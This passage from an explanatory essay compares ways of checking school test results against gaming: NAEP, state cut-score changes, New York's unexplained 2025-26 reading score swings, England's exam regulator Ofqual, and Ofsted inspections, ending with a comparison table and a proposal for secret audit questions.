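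Those main tests went ahead in early 2026. Contractors do most of the work in schools, so NAEP can keep going with very few federal employees. But too few people may be left to check the contractors' work or notice when a change in the sample or scoring has made results no longer comparable with earlier years. NAEP's two-year results are already imprecise, and a smaller sample would make them more so.

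Federal control also means that one administration can weaken NAEP as a check on all 50 states at once. Much of NAEP's value was that no state could weaken it on its own.

### States that move their own cut scores

A state can raise its pass rate by lowering the cut score, without any change in what schools do or what pupils learn. In the ten-pupil school described earlier, four pupils reached the cut score of 24. If the state lowered it to 22, six would pass, and the rate would rise from 40 to 60 percent.

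A state can have good reasons to change a cut score. The old one may have been unrealistic, or the state may have rewritten its curriculum. Oklahoma and Wisconsin both reported much higher pass rates in 2024 after changing their cut scores, and Illinois lowered some of its cut scores in 2025. Such changes do harm mainly when officials present the new pass rate as progress, or when the public can't compare it with the old one. Newsday reported that New York had revised its cut scores so often that outside experts complained it was nearly impossible to follow pupils' progress.

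A new test also breaks the trend. New Jersey introduced one in 2026, and Chalkbeat's *State test scores for Newark are out* (2026) warned readers against comparing the results with earlier ones. In the data reardon and colleagues collected, more than a third of the state trends broke between one NAEP test and the next, and five out of six did from 2013 to 2015, when many states adopted new standards.

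A state that changes its test or cut scores could publish results under both the old and new versions for a year. A new cut score needs only a second calculation from the same answers. For a new test, a sample of pupils would have to take both versions, which costs more but would prevent years of argument.

### New York reviews its own test

In 2025 New York's reading scores rose sharply in the younger grades. The statewide share of third-graders who were proficient rose from 43 to 54 percent, according to Newsday. *New York student test scores rise, but concerns linger* (2025) reported that English scores rose in 634 of about 712 districts, compared with 296 the year before. New York City officials credited the city's new reading curriculum, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC students post significant gains in reading and math* (2025). The state education department insisted in *New York State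 Education Department Releases 2024-25 State Assessment Results* that it had not made the tests easier or manipulated the cut scores.

The gains disappeared in 2026, when the share of New York City pupils who were proficient fell by nearly 14 percentage points in third grade, nearly 6 in fourth and 13 in fifth. Results swung similarly in other districts. In August EdTrust-New York (2026), an advocacy group that had also questioned the 2025 gains, called for an independent audit. The group pointed out that pupils had made steady progress on the separate reading tests that the city's schools give at least three times a year.

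New York State reviewed the test itself. In November it announced that it had found no errors in the calculations or procedures but could not identify the cause of the steep drops in reading scores (Zimmer, 2026, *New York finds no errors in steep reading score drops*).

Several explanations for the swings in New York City's reading scores don't fit the evidence well. Chalkbeat's *NYC's unexplained test score swings prompt experts to question reading results* (2026) reports that the number of pupils tested in the city had hardly changed in the early grades. The curriculum can't explain similar swings in districts that did not use it. The state finished moving its tests onto computers in 2026, but fifth-graders had used computers since 2024. The economist Emily Oster noted that scores that jumped in fourth grade had fallen back by the time the same pupils reached fifth, and suggested a technical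 error in comparing one year with another. The department called this speculation.

Linking error is possible even when the calculations are correct, because the choice of repeated questions can skew the results. But ordinary linking error seems too small to explain the whole swing. If scores follow a bell curve, the statewide rise in third grade was about 0.28 SD. One estimate that reardon and colleagues use, for a test with 44 repeated questions, implies a typical error of about 0.045 SD each time a test maker links two years' tests. The error would be larger on a test with fewer repeated questions, but it would have to be several times larger to account for the whole swing.

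A real rise and fall of that size is also hard to believe. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a testing consultancy, told Chalkbeat that it made no sense. Andrew Ho, a member of the state's technical advisory committee and a co-author of *Two Watches*, thought the shifts probably reflected some change in learning, but less than the scores indicated.

NAEP may not settle the question because it was given in 2024 and 2026, when New York's scores were about the same, and not at the peak in between. Audit questions like those the state once let researchers try would have been much more useful if the state had kept a secret set of them in each year's test.

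The people who vouched for the test had ties to it. NWEA, the company that supplies it, said it had checked the results with an outside party and had high confidence in them. NWEA also wrote the 2024 technical report under a state contract, as NYSED's *New York State Testing Program 2024* (2024) shows. The state pays the experts on its advisory committee. These ties don't mean that their work was poor, and one of the committee's chairs, Marianne Perie, told Chalkbeat that "there may have been an issue last year that we missed". But a parent who distrusts the state has little reason to be reassured by the state's own review.

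Marion also told Chalkbeat that education officials are eager to have experts investigate unusual declines but not unusual gains. This would bias results even if everyone were honest. If errors are as likely to raise scores as to lower them, but officials look for and correct only the ones that lower them, published scores will be too high on average. A state could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a change in either direction triggers an outside review.

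### An exam regulator in England

In England, exam boards write and mark GCSEs and A-levels (the main school exams at 18), and a separate regulator, Ofqual, oversees the boards. Ofqual answers to Parliament, not to the education minister. Schools choose which board to use, so without regulation a board could attract customers by making its exams easier.

In 2012 Ofqual investigated a dispute over GCSE English grades and concluded that many teachers had marked their own pupils' coursework too generously. Teachers were under pressure to get pupils to a C, the grade that counted in the performance tables. England later moved most GCSEs towards final exams with outside marking.

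The pandemic tested the independence and usefulness of the regulator, Ofqual. When the government cancelled exams in 2020, it asked Ofqual to keep grades close to those of earlier years. Ofqual's algorithm lowered about 40 percent of the A-level grades that teachers in England had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days after public protests. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 25 percent in 2019 to about 45 percent in 2021, when teachers decided the grades. Ofqual then brought the share down to about 27 percent by 2023.

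Ministers could override Ofqual, the exam regulator, in a crisis, and Ofqual's own method had been unfair to some pupils. But Ofqual later reversed most of the grade inflation, which is politically difficult because it means giving lower grades to pupils who are no weaker than those in earlier years. A state education department that also has to defend its schools' record would probably find this harder than Ofqual did.

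### What inspectors can find

Inspectors can notice things that tests don't record, such as a school dropping music for a term or spending every lesson on past papers. The main evidence that inspection limits gaming comes from *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (Hussain, 2015), a study of Ofsted and English primary schools.

Pupils take national tests in May of their last year at primary school. Hussain compared schools that failed an inspection early in the school year with schools that failed one after the tests. Both groups were weak enough to fail, but only the first had time to respond before the tests. Pupils in the first group did better, and the gains were still visible after they had moved to secondary school. Hussain also looked for signs that failed schools had kept weak pupils out of the tests, and found none.

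The lasting gains are good evidence that the pupils had learned something, because coaching for a primary school test should be of little use years later. But Hussain did not test whether inspectors can recognise gaming. The failed schools may have avoided gaming because they expected inspectors to return, or because teaching better was the quickest way to improve from such a low start.

Inspectors' judgments are less consistent than marks on a multiple-choice test, though it isn't clear by how much. In a trial that Ofsted published in 2017, two inspectors judged each school separately and agreed in 22 of 24 cases. These were short visits to primary schools already rated good, so most of the decisions were probably easy. Schools can also prepare a performance for a visit, as they did for the Victorian inspectors, and very short notice only partly prevents this.

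An inspector's rating can also become a high-stakes measure. After the head teacher Ruth Perry took her own life in 2023, a coroner found that an Ofsted inspection had contributed to her death. In September 2024 Ofsted stopped giving state schools a single overall grade. Since November 2025 it has issued report cards that grade several areas separately on a five-point scale, from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". Schools now have less reason to put one grade ahead of everything else, but they have more grades to worry about. It is too early to know whether the change has reduced gaming.

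### How the checks compare

| Check | Independence | Precision | Cost | Main way to distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAEP | High for states, but depends on federal support | Poor for one state over two years, better over longer periods | High in total, low per school | Change which pupils are in the grade or the sample |
| National Reference Test | High, under Ofqual | Good for the country, none for schools | Moderate | Leak the reused questions |
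| Audit questions in the official test | Depends on who writes them | Promising for a state, unproven for a school | Low once the questions exist | Learn the questions if the state reuses them |
| A state's review of its own test | Low | Depends on access to the data | Low | Investigate only the declines |
| Exam regulator | Fairly high, though ministers can intervene | Good for national standards | Moderate | Political pressure |
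| School inspection | High if inspectors do not answer to the school or its district | Limited for any one visit | High per school | Stage a performance for the visit |

A school can do very little to distort NAEP results, but those results also don't reveal much about that school. Inspectors can examine a single school closely, but a state the size of Texas would need thousands of visits to cover every school even once.

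Inspectors could use audit questions to decide which schools to visit. A state might choose the 100 schools with the largest unexplained gaps between scores on ordinary and audit questions, and another 100 at random. The random visits would show how often schools with normal gaps teach narrowly, and so how many cases the audit questions miss. Someone other than the state's testing company should write the audit questions. Several states could share the cost of paying an outside body to maintain a secret pool of them, which would also prevent any one state from quietly replacing the questions when its results were embarrassing.
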